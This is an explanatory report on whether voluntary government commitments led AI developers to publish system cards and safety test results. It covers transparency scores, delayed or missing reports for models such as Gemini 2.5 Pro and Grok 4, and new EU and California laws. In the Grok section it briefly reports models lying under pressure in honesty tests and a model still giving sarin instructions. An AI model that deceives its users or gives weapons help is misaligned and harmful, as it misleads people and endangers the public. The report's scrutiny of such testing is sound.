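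Some of the other judgments look uneven. OpenAI had the highest overall score, 25 out of 30, but missed the points for limitations and appropriate uses. Wang and colleagues accepted that OpenAI's o1 system card described several safety problems, but did not think it covered the model's limitations comprehensively. Google got the same point for a short section at the end of a technical report, and Cohere got it for listing the languages its model supports. On societal risks, OpenAI earned credit partly for assessing weapons risks. Meta's card for Llama 3.3 also covered weapons, but Meta didn't get the point because the card left out fairness and bias.

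The two scorers initially agreed 75.6% of the time. If they had awarded points at random, at about the rate in the final scores, they would have agreed about half the time, so their agreement was roughly midway between chance and perfect. The whole team then discussed the disputed cases. One reporting item is worth 14 percentage points on a seven-item scale, so the gap between OpenAI, with five points, and IBM, with six, means little. Scoring errors are less likely to explain why seven companies received no safety points.

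An earlier check had a similar result. In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues report that the magazine found more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of progress on public reporting.

### Why the early signatories scored higher

The July 2023 signatories led the September group overall (69.0% against 44.6%), and Frontier Model Forum members led all other signatories (74.4% against 40.7%). These are nearly the same comparison, because Inflection was the only July signatory outside the Forum.

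The overall scores also include points that had little to do with how a company behaved. A company whose flagship model did not generate audio or images got all four points for watermarking. Palantir got those four, plus three for protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) because the scorers did not think it had a frontier model to protect. Together these made up half of its 14 points. Membership alone earned each Forum member two points for sharing information, or almost seven percentage points of its score.

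The seven reporting items avoid these problems, and splitting them shows where the groups differ.

| Group | Four descriptive items | Three safety items | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Forum members, all July 2023 | 92% | 67% | 81% |
| Inflection, July 2023 | 75% | 0% | 43% |
| Eight September 2023 signatories | 91% | 21% | 61% |
| Apple, July 2024 | 25% | 0% | 14% |

The September signatories described their products about as fully as the Forum members did. Almost all of the difference between the groups is that the Forum members reported more safety results. Both groups had promised to publish the same information, so a more demanding promise does not explain the difference.

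Several things could explain the difference. The Forum members built more powerful models, so they had more reason to test for weapons risks and more money for testing. They were also one another's closest rivals. Forum membership cannot explain all of the difference, because Meta published a safety section with Llama 2 ten months before it joined.

Inflection is the only company that signed early but was not in this peer group, and it earned no safety points. Its overall score was 36.7%, the same as Adobe's and Stability AI's. Wang and colleagues also give 36.7% for Palantir and Scale AI in their text, but their table of individual scores lists 46.7% and 40.0%, and only the table's figures reproduce the published group averages. The written justifications for Scale AI's score support one point fewer than the table. By the table's figures, most of the September group outscored Inflection.

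One company is weak evidence, and Inflection was unusual. It lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024, so by the scoring date it may not have had the people to write a safety report. The staff losses cannot be the whole explanation, though. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note that Inflection was already well below average in the index's first edition, in October 2023, when it still had its staff.

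Amazon signed on the same day as Inflection and was also well below average that October. By the end of 2024 it had published a technical report and model card for its Nova models, including tests for weapons risks, and it earned six of the seven reporting points. If the promise worked, a company that had published little before should have improved in this way. But Amazon also joined the Forum in May 2024, and Nova was competing with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all published such reports. Either the promise or these other factors could explain Amazon's improvement, but Inflection's record shows that signing alone was not enough to produce one.

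The evidence that signing mattered looks strongest for IBM and Nvidia. Both signed in September 2023, neither belonged to the Forum, and both earned six of the seven points, more than Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI. They published material on societal risks and results from adversarial testing, as the White House had asked. But they included no tests for severe risks such as biological weapons, the most distinctive part of a leading developer's system card. If they had been copying OpenAI or Anthropic closely, they would probably have at least attempted such tests. They seem instead to have been completing the easier parts of the White House list, or answering business customers' questions about bias and reliability.

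These scores can't show whether IBM and Nvidia changed anything after signing. Wang and colleagues scored companies at only one point in time, and their automated search covered what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", more than six months before the first signatures. A company could therefore earn a point for a practice it had adopted before it signed.

### The transparency index from 2023 to 2025

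The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closest to a series of measurements over time. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering topics from a model's training data to the effects of its use. Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the index, and two of them, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on it, so the two sources are not fully independent.

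| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Source of the information | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | The researchers gathered public information and let companies contest the scores | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | Every company submitted a report and could disclose new facts in it | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | New 100 | Seven companies submitted reports and the researchers compiled the other six | 41 | 95 |

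Changes in method account for much of the apparent rise after the White House promises and much of the apparent sharp fall that followed.

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that even the best companies scored only between 47 and 54, which shows how much they still withheld soon after signing the White House promises. This first edition of the index came out three months after the July signing and a month after the September one, so there are no earlier scores to show whether companies had withheld more before signing.

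Much of the 2024 rise came from disclosures that companies made for the index itself. They used their submissions to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. If each new disclosure earned a point, the average without them would have been about 41, only slightly above the 2023 figure. The second edition also included companies that the first had not. The episode is still relevant to what makes companies publish. The White House did not score companies, whereas a team of academics asked specific questions, said it would score the answers, and within about seven months had obtained facts from every company it scored twice.

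Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced its indicators, set stricter requirements for several, and scored some companies that had not cooperated. The average would probably have fallen even if no company had changed its behaviour. Some of the decline also reflected less disclosure. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computing power and energy it used to train its model, but it did not in 2025.

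Only six companies appear in all three editions of the index: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All except AI21 Labs signed the promise at the White House in July 2023, and AI21 Labs never signed it. In 2023 Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second among the six. By 2025 they were last and second to last, while AI21 Labs had risen from 25 points to 66 and was ahead of all five signatories. This suggests that the promise did not steadily push companies towards openness, although the index covers much that the promise did not.

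Only a minority of the index's indicators cover things that belong in a system card. In the 2025 version, 34 cover the inputs to a model, such as training data, computing power and labour, and another 36 cover its distribution and use. A developer could therefore write an excellent system card and still score badly on the index.

The researchers' remarks on risk are more relevant than the averages. In 2023, they found all ten companies opaque about risks and mitigations. Two years later, Wan and colleagues wrote that companies "tend to disclose evaluations of model capabilities and risks", though often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. The companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and the effects of their models' use. Safety results seem to have become more common while the average score hardly moved, as one would expect if system cards were spreading.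 This also fits the promise view's prediction that companies would first add what the White House had requested. But they had other reasons to prefer this order, such as the risk of copyright suits, which published lists of training data can invite and published safety tests rarely do.

### Signatories compared with companies that never signed

The 2025 edition is more useful for comparing companies at one date, because it included DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time. Wan and colleagues divided the 13 companies into top, middle and bottom groups, which averaged 78, 36 and 15. The next table lists those groups alongside the two government promises and the seven reporting items.

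| Developer | White House | Seoul | Reporting items, end of 2024 | 2025 index | Reports or models behind the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | May 2024 | 5 of 7 | Middle | GPT-4 card, March 2023; GPT-6 Astra card, September 2026 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | May 2024 | 7 of 7 | Middle | Claude 2 card, July 2023; Fable 5.2 card, November 2026 |
| Google | July 2023 | May 2024 | 6 of 7 | Middle | PaLM 2 report, May 2023; Gemini 2.5 |
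| Meta | July 2023 | May 2024 | 5 of 7 | Middle | Llama 2 paper, July 2023; Llama 3.3 card, 2024; Llama 4 |
| Amazon | July 2023 | May 2024 | 6 of 7 | Middle | Nova report and card, 2024 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | May 2024 | 5 of 7 | Not scored | Phi-4 report and card, 2024 |
| Inflection | July 2023 | May 2024 | 3 of 7 | Not scored | Documentation for Pi 3.0 |
| IBM | September 2023 | May 2024 | 6 of 7 | Top | Granite 3.0 report and card, 2024 |
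| Nvidia | September 2023 | February 2025 | 6 of 7 | Not scored | Nemotron-4 report and cards, 2024 |
| Cohere | September 2023 | May 2024 | 5 of 7 | Not scored | Command R card, 2024 |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 4 of 7 | Not scored | Stable Diffusion 3.5 card, 2024 |
| Mistral AI | No | May 2024 | Not scored | Bottom | Mixtral card, 2023; Mistral Medium 3 |
| xAI | No | May 2024 | Not scored | Bottom | Grok 3 |
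| Zhipu | No | May 2024 | Not scored | Not scored | None |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Not scored | Middle | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Alibaba | No | No | Not scored | Middle | Qwen 3 |
| Moonshot AI | No | No | Not scored | Not scored | Its agent, in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* |

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta published reports before they signed, so their cases fit the imitation view and the selection effect better than the view that the promise started the practice. The promise may have kept them reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic were still publishing long system cards in the autumn of 2026, under a president who had not asked for the 2023 commitments.

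No single view explains what all the September signatories did. IBM and Nvidia did much of what they had promised, and Cohere did some of it. Stability AI published a model card that described uses and limitations, but the company received no credit for safety results.

Signatories did only slightly better on the 2025 index than companies that had signed neither agreement. The published group averages imply a mean score of about 48 for the six White House signatories in the index and a little over 40 for the five non-signatories. The difference is due to IBM, which scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. Without IBM, the signatories average about 38. The non-signatories varied, from AI21 Labs and Writer, which sell to businesses and scored well, to Midjourney, which makes an image generator and scored 14.

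Comparing companies of the same type is fairer. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all release powerful models that anyone can download. Meta signed both sets of commitments and the two Chinese companies signed neither, yet Wan and colleagues put all three among the more opaque of the open developers, with an average of 30. This comparison shows no sign that Meta's two promises made it more transparent overall. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a company can earn many of the index's points by explaining how it built a model. DeepSeek could earn those points and still publish little about whether its model helps people make weapons.

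The evidence from image generators is more favourable to the promise. Stability AI, which signed, told the public what its model was for and where it failed. Midjourney, which did not sign, shared nothing about its model's risks or its steps to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. But Stability AI already scored well above average in the October 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a month after it signed. It released its models openly, and developers of open models generally scored higher in that edition because they disclosed more about data, labour and computing power. The difference between the two companies probably began before the White House was involved.

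The companies that signed only in Seoul scored lowest. xAI scored 14, and Mistral AI's score, inferred from group averages, was between 16 and 18. Stanford HAI found that xAI, like Midjourney, disclosed nothing about risks or mitigations. Supporters of the White House promise would expect low scores from xAI and Mistral AI, which had not accepted its detailed list of contents, but DeepSeek and Alibaba had made no promise at all and scored about twice as high. The Seoul text seems to have had no detectable effect on how much xAI and Mistral AI disclosed.

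Mistral AI is the only Seoul signatory outside the White House group with index scores from before and after it signed, and its score fell by 37 points between May 2024 and December 2025. Part of the fall is due to the method, because Mistral AI submitted its own report in 2024 but the researchers had to compile one for it in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). However, they also compiled Anthropic's 2025 report, and Anthropic lost only five points. A company that leaves the report to the researchers can still avoid a low score if it has already published a long system card.

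The two studies did not score Zhipu or Moonshot AI, which would be useful to compare because both are Chinese developers and only Zhipu signed in Seoul. Moonshot AI did poorly in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, but without a comparable score for Zhipu, that result can't show whether signing made a difference.

The five Forum members in the index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from being first. This sounds like peer emulation, with each company trying to be no worse than the others. The researchers also found that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed much the same things, with Anthropic earning nearly every point that OpenAI did and some that it didn't. If companies imitate each other, we would expect this kind of overlap between those that share former staff and outside evaluators. But all five also signed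 the same promise on the same day, so the promise could have made them similar too.

Their second interpretation fits both theories less well. Because scores varied so much, they concluded that a company's transparency depends more on how much the company values it than on industry-wide pressures. IBM and xAI faced many of the same pressures in 2025, yet their scores were 81 points apart. If that is right, willingness to publish is largely a trait companies already have when a government asks them to sign. IBM signed everything it was offered and published nearly everything the researchers asked about, while Meta signed just as much but saw its score fall by half in a year.

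Customers may also influence what companies publish. The three highest scorers on the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and only IBM had signed a government promise. A bank that wants to know what data went into a model can refuse to buy until it finds out. This pressure works better for disclosures about training data and reliability than for those about biological weapons. That may explain why companies that sell to businesses did well on the index, while Wang and colleagues gave IBM and Nvidia no points for severe-risk tests.

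### What a sound comparison would need

A better study would start before July 2023 and follow both signatories and similar companies that never signed. Researchers could then compare how much each group changed:

effect of signing = (change among signatories) − (change among the others)

Suppose signatories published safety results with 30% of their models before July 2023 and 70% afterwards, while other companies went from 20% to 50%. Signatories improved by 40 percentage points and the others by 30, so the estimated effect of the promise is 10 points. Comparing only the later figures would give 20. Comparing the changes removes differences that existed before anyone signed, but it assumes that the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same pace. That is a large assumption because the signatories include most of the richest developers.

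Neither source can show whether signing changed what companies published. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, at a single date. The index includes companies that did not sign, but it began after both rounds of signatures in 2023, and its researchers changed the questions before they first scored DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The study would also need to cover every significant release, not just flagships, because a company is most likely to neglect reporting on smaller or hurried ones. Anthropic was the only company to earn all seven reporting points, but three of its points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from the card it had written for the older Claude 3. Researchers should also record launch and publication dates, because a report published with the model and one published three months late look the same in a year-end snapshot. Ideally, the people scoring the reports would not know which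 companies had signed.

The September 2023 signatories would be the most informative group, because most of them had more room to improve than the leading developers. AI21 Labs could serve as a comparison for Cohere, and Midjourney for Stability AI.

Even a careful study would have trouble detecting an effect among so few companies. Leaving out Palantir and Scale AI, the September group has six companies with models of their own. Suppose five of the six began to publish safety results within a year of signing, and only two of six comparison companies did so. If signing made no difference and the seven companies that began reporting were scattered at random among the 12, a result at least this favourable to the promise would still occur about one time in eight.

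## What happened when developers released models without a report

A reporting promise is hardest to keep when a company has an important model ready to launch but no report to go with it, and yearly scores miss these moments. Critics have complained about at least five such releases since February 2025. Their arguments and the companies' replies help show what each side thought a developer owed the public, and why.

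| Release | Launch | Report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | System card, 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short model card, 16 April 2025; detailed test results, 28 April 2025 | 22 days; 34 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | OpenAI declined to publish a system card | None published |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card, 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
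| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | Only a card for its sister model, GPT-5.4 Thinking | None of its own |

These are cases that somebody noticed and objected to, so they can't show how often companies publish late. They are better evidence of what happens afterwards.

### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, it announced that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but it published no model card. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* noted that the announcement did not mention safety, and quoted the White House promise and its scope clause to argue that Google had broken its word. The July 2023 clause covered the model on either reading, because by Google's own account the model was ahead of the best models of the day, and so also well ahead of those of July 2023.

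Google gave more than one explanation. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model went into full production. But TIME later reported that Google had opened the model days earlier to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.

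In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, published on 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) compared the missing card with Google's promises at the White House and in Seoul, and with the G7 code. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told them that such lapses were "particularly disappointing" because the companies had volunteered to produce these reports.

A week later Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which had only a brief section on safety tests. Bankston called it "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025). He suspected that Google either had not finished its tests or was holding back the results until every user had the model. A Google spokesperson replied that any suggestion of a broken commitment was "inaccurate". On 28 April the company added detailed results, which showed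 significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

Google's denial is defensible because the White House promise set no deadline. But by then people had used the model for almost five weeks without knowing how it had done on tests for dangerous capabilities, and a deadline would have prevented that.

It is less clear whether the criticism led Google to publish the card. Google had already told Fortune that one was coming, so the complaints may only have sped up its release. In the April card, Google promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences", but by 9 May it had updated the card and replaced that sentence with one about updating model cards from time to time. Google may simply have decided to put such results in the card itself.

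Google was more careful with its next step. It explained in *Gemini 2.5*, a blog post from later that spring, that it was taking extra time for safety evaluations of Deep Think, a stronger reasoning mode, because the mode was "defining the frontier". Google had also placed Gemini 2.5 Pro at the frontier, so the company may have learned from the episode.

### The letter from UK parliamentarians

In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (29 August 2025), 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI, a campaign group, gathered the signatures by having volunteers email their representatives, so the letter is better evidence that campaigners could use the promise than that the signatories had been following Google's model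 cards.

The signatories had good reason to cite paragraph VIII, under which companies explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. Google had declined to tell journalists whether the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, had examined the model. The Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing a model card, but refusing to say whether the institute was involved is hard to reconcile with paragraph VIII. In a background paper, PauseAI drew the same distinction, accusing Google of violating only the "spirit" of the commitment to assess risks but explicitly violating paragraph VIII.

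The parliamentarians rejected the "experimental" label as an excuse and asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. They also asked the company to publish a timetable for future safety reports and to disclose who outside the company tested each model and when.

Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments. But it also disclosed that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the Institute only after the model's release, and that outside testers including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had received it too. Google thus supplied much of the information that paragraph VIII covers, but five months after launch, when critics publicly asked for it and cited a specific clause. Neither TIME nor Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that Google had agreed to the wider demands for a timetable and a new definition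 of deployment.

### Two exceptions at OpenAI

OpenAI's deep research is an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. At launch, only subscribers to the company's $200-a-month Pro plan could use it. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) gave no safety results. It did report that the agent scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, about twice the score of the next-best system it listed.

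Mowshowitz, in *We're in Deep Research*, called this "strongly against the spirit" of the White House and Seoul commitments. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, accepted that a company could learn from a limited release, but objected that a high price did not mean "anything goes". The next day, OpenAI added a note to its announcement saying that it had rated the system medium risk and would publish a system card when it extended access to the cheaper Plus plan.

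OpenAI's position, as Mowshowitz understood it, was that releasing a model to Pro subscribers alone did not trigger its duty to disclose, but releasing one to Plus users, free users or outside developers did. The White House promise covers "public" releases without defining the word, so OpenAI could argue this. But the reading is generous to OpenAI, because anyone willing to pay could use the system, including someone planning to misuse it. Mowshowitz suspected that OpenAI had rushed the launch to respond to DeepSeek's R1 model, but acknowledged that nobody had confirmed this.

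OpenAI published its *Deep research System Card* (2025) on 25 February. It rated the system as medium risk in all four areas that it tracked: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI's rules did not allow it to deploy a model rated above medium. By then, Pro users had been using a system at that limit for three weeks, with only a short note about its safety.

GPT-4.1 is different because OpenAI did not plan to publish a card for it. Members of the public had been using the model for two weeks before its April launch. Willison noted that a presenter let slip during the launch livestream that it was Quasar, an anonymous model that had been available on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

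According to Kahn and Nolan, OpenAI justified not publishing a card by saying that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because the company's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. Like Rowan's cheaper model in the earlier example, GPT-4.1 fell within the July 2023 clause only if the frontier stayed at the level of GPT-4. OpenAI advertised it as better than GPT-4o, one of GPT-4's successors. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI had found some risks in GPT-4o, though below its thresholds for withholding a model, and that outsiders could not tell whether the more capable GPT-4.1 had crossed those thresholds.

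By excusing GPT-4.1 as not a frontier model, OpenAI in effect accepted that frontier models need a report. It followed that rule the same week by publishing a safety report with its stronger models, o3 and o4-mini. The rule resembles the White House scope clause, but OpenAI may have taken it from its own Preparedness Framework. Either way, the rule did not cover GPT-4.1, which OpenAI was selling as an improvement on a model that had its own system card.

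### xAI's Grok 4

Elon Musk introduced Grok 4 in a livestream on 9 July 2025, calling it "better than Ph.D. level", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025). The day before, an earlier version of the chatbot had made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Nolan (2025) wrote in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had published no report on the new model and had not responded when Fortune asked whether one existed.

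xAI had signed only the weaker Seoul commitments. A model that its developer presented as the smartest in the world was within their scope even on the strict reading, and xAI had offered little of the transparency described in paragraphs VII and VIII.

Researchers at rival companies objected on different grounds. Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless" and a break with "industry best practices followed by other major AI labs". In the remarks quoted in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*, both compared xAI with other developers and neither mentioned Seoul. Barak's examples of companies that publish system cards included DeepSeek, which had signed no commitment, so he can't have been holding xAI to a promise made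 to a government.

Both men worked for competitors, as Barak acknowledged, and their employers stood to gain if xAI looked careless. Marks did admit that OpenAI and Google had problems with their own reporting. The scandal over the antisemitic posts also made Grok easy to criticize. xAI had released earlier versions without publishing safety tests, so the missing system card alone may not have been enough to make rivals speak up.

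Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI published the results in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), six weeks after launch. On a test of practical virology, Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71%, against 22% for human experts. In a test that pressured it to lie, it contradicted its own beliefs in 43% of cases. xAI also described filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons. But *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, reports that the model had no meaningful safeguards when it came out in July and that in late August it would still give instructions for making sarin. If that is right, the public had access to expert-level help with biology before xAI had put meaningful safeguards in place or published the report.

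The card's contents fit the imitation view better than the promise view. xAI tested persuasion with an OpenAI evaluation and flattery with an Anthropic one, and it cited OpenAI's o1 system card. It explained its approach by referring to its own Risk Management Framework and did not mention the Seoul commitments. Its handling of outside testing also fell short of paragraph VIII. The first version of the card named the UK AI Security Institute as a tester of Grok 4's hacking abilities, according to the AI Lab Watch post. A day or two later, xAI removed the name without announcing the change, leaving only a reference to "third-party testing".

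Few people seem to have noticed the card. On 29 August, nine days after the date on the card, TIME reported that xAI had not yet released any safety report for Grok 4.

Even so, xAI kept publishing cards. It reused the refusal test from the Grok 4 card in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), as we would expect if its first report had become a template. By August 2026 it was keeping a change log, which records corrections to several test results five days after the first version of its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

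Criticism from rivals could explain this new habit, but so could European law. In the Grok 4 card, xAI said the versions it had tested were available to customers "including in the EU", where new duties for model developers had begun that month.

xAI publishes model cards regularly, but outside graders still do not rate it as safe. About a week after the Grok 4 card, xAI released a coding model that lied in 71.9% of cases on the same honesty test, above the 50% limit in xAI's own framework. The company published the figure and argued that it was not a serious concern for a coding tool. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave xAI a failing grade and moved it from fourth place to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

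### GPT-5.4 Pro in 2026

OpenAI released two versions of GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. Its *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) came out the same day but covered only the standard version. OpenAI sold the other, GPT-5.4 Pro, to people who wanted the best possible performance on hard tasks.

In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best system in the world for several kinds of risky work, including biological research. While testing another company's model, they had accidentally spent $6,000 running GPT-5.2 Pro on a biology benchmark instead of the cheaper Thinking version. The Pro version did much better, and when they looked for OpenAI's own safety results to compare, they found none.

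Mahajan and the co-author then corrected the post after readers pointed out something they had missed. A Pro version is probably the Thinking model with more computing power, used to work on several attempts at once. OpenAI had said in its GPT-5 card that it regarded results for the Thinking version as "strong proxies" for Pro. It had still tested GPT-5 Pro separately on biology, where the model was close to a risk threshold. Mahajan and the co-author could not tell whether OpenAI had done the same for GPT-5.4 Pro, and stood by their call for independent testing.

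Whether the commitments covered GPT-5.4 Pro depends on what counts as a model. The White House asked for reports on new models, and OpenAI could say it had reported on this one under another name. That argument is less convincing because the Seoul commitments also cover systems. Brundage had made a similar objection when OpenAI released o3-pro without a card, arguing that a system card should by definition cover more than the model.

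Mahajan and the co-author wrote that they had assumed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would publish something like a model card with every leading model. They did not base their complaint on either promise. One commenter thought the remedy was to lobby state legislators.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explained that the company generally used the standard model's results for GPT-5.5 Pro, but tested Pro separately where the extra computing power could change the risk. This answers much of the criticism. But it is weak evidence that the criticism worked, because OpenAI had given nearly the same explanation for GPT-5.

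### How critics and governments responded

| Release | Within the scope of a promise? | What the critics mainly appealed to |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research | Probably, unless a $200 plan is not a public release | The White House and Seoul commitments |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | The White House and Seoul commitments and the G7 code |
| GPT-4.1 | Only if the White House frontier is fixed at July 2023 | A general retreat from safety reporting |
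| Grok 4 | Yes, but only under the weaker Seoul text | What rivals publish, though Fortune also cited Seoul |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Unclear, because it may not count as a separate model | What leading developers usually publish |

Journalists, policy experts and legislators were the most likely to quote a promise. They had no experience running a safety team, and a signed text let them accuse a company of something specific. Google's disclosure about the UK AI Security Institute is the best evidence that quoting a promise can work.

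When researchers at rival companies complained about missing reports, they pointed to their own employers' practice. This is good evidence of a norm among peers, although the promises may have helped create it, since both OpenAI and Anthropic had told the White House that they would publish reports. By the time of GPT-5.4 Pro, a missing system card could draw complaints without anyone basing them on the promises made in 2023 or in Seoul. This one case doesn't show that the promises had been forgotten, but the expectation of a card no longer seemed to depend on them.

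The governments behind the promises showed little sign of trying to enforce them. Neither Fortune nor TIME reported a response from the American, British or South Korean government to any of the four cases from 2025. Officials may have complained in private. The UK AI Security Institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it was in contact with Google. But other companies would not have learned from a private complaint that a late report had consequences.

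Companies had little political reason to fear consequences for releasing a model without a report. Nolan and Kahn noted that Vice-President JD Vance put growth ahead of AI safety at the Paris summit in February 2025. Peter Kyle, later Britain's technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, according to TIME, Britain had delayed its plans to regulate AI to stay closer to the Trump administration.

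Google and OpenAI published benchmark scores when they launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research and GPT-5.4 Pro, but published safety results later or not at all. This fits the explanation based on customers, because buyers want to know immediately whether a model is better than the one they already use and are less likely to wait for the results of a virology test.

All five releases came after January 2025, when the officials who had obtained the White House promises left office. The promise view predicts this timing if companies had been publishing on time for fear of political embarrassment. But competition also intensified that winter, when DeepSeek released R1, and that could have caused the same delays. The imitation view predicts that one company's late report would encourage others, and the cases from February to July 2025 look a little like that. xAI doesn't fit the pattern, because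 it had never published reports before. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 doesn't fit either, because OpenAI published a safety report on launch day even though Google and xAI were both being criticized for late reports.

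## Whether law has replaced the promises as the cause since 2025

The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, five days before OpenAI released GPT-5. A California law on model reports took effect on 1 January 2026, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The largest developers now have a legal reason to report on their models, regardless of what they promised the White House in 2023. But these laws came more than two years after OpenAI's card for GPT-4, and a developer could comply with all of them while publishing far less than OpenAI and Anthropic do.

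### Model reports in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers to the public. These stricter duties generally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

A code of practice from July 2025 turns the Act's brief duties into detailed steps. Developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign the code, which is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories can show they comply with the Act by following the code, while other developers have to show it another way.

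*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure for the most advanced models. Before putting a model on the market, a developer identifies its systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again. The developer describes this process in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

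EU confidentiality rules protect what a developer sends to the AI Office, and the public may see much less. Signatories publish a summary of a Model Report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive details. The code is therefore a good explanation for why a company runs certain tests and writes them up, but a weaker one for why it publishes a long system card.

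Under the code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories keep documentation on each model up to date and give relevant information to companies that build products on it. According to the OECD's review of the first Hiroshima reports, many business suppliers already did something similar through contracts.

The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Of the 26 companies that made promises at the White House or in Seoul, nine have signed at least part of the code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

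Meta had signed both sets of promises but refused to sign the code. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainties and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta still has to obey the Act. Its refusal suggests that a company may be much more willing to sign a text nobody will check than one a regulator will use.

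The duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from 2 August 2026 the Commission could demand information, get access to models or order a recall. Since then it has also been able to fine a developer up to €15 million, or up to 3% of worldwide turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million.

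### California's transparency reports

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the full text. The law applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

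Every frontier developer has to publish a "transparency report" before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Most of the required contents would fit on one page:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

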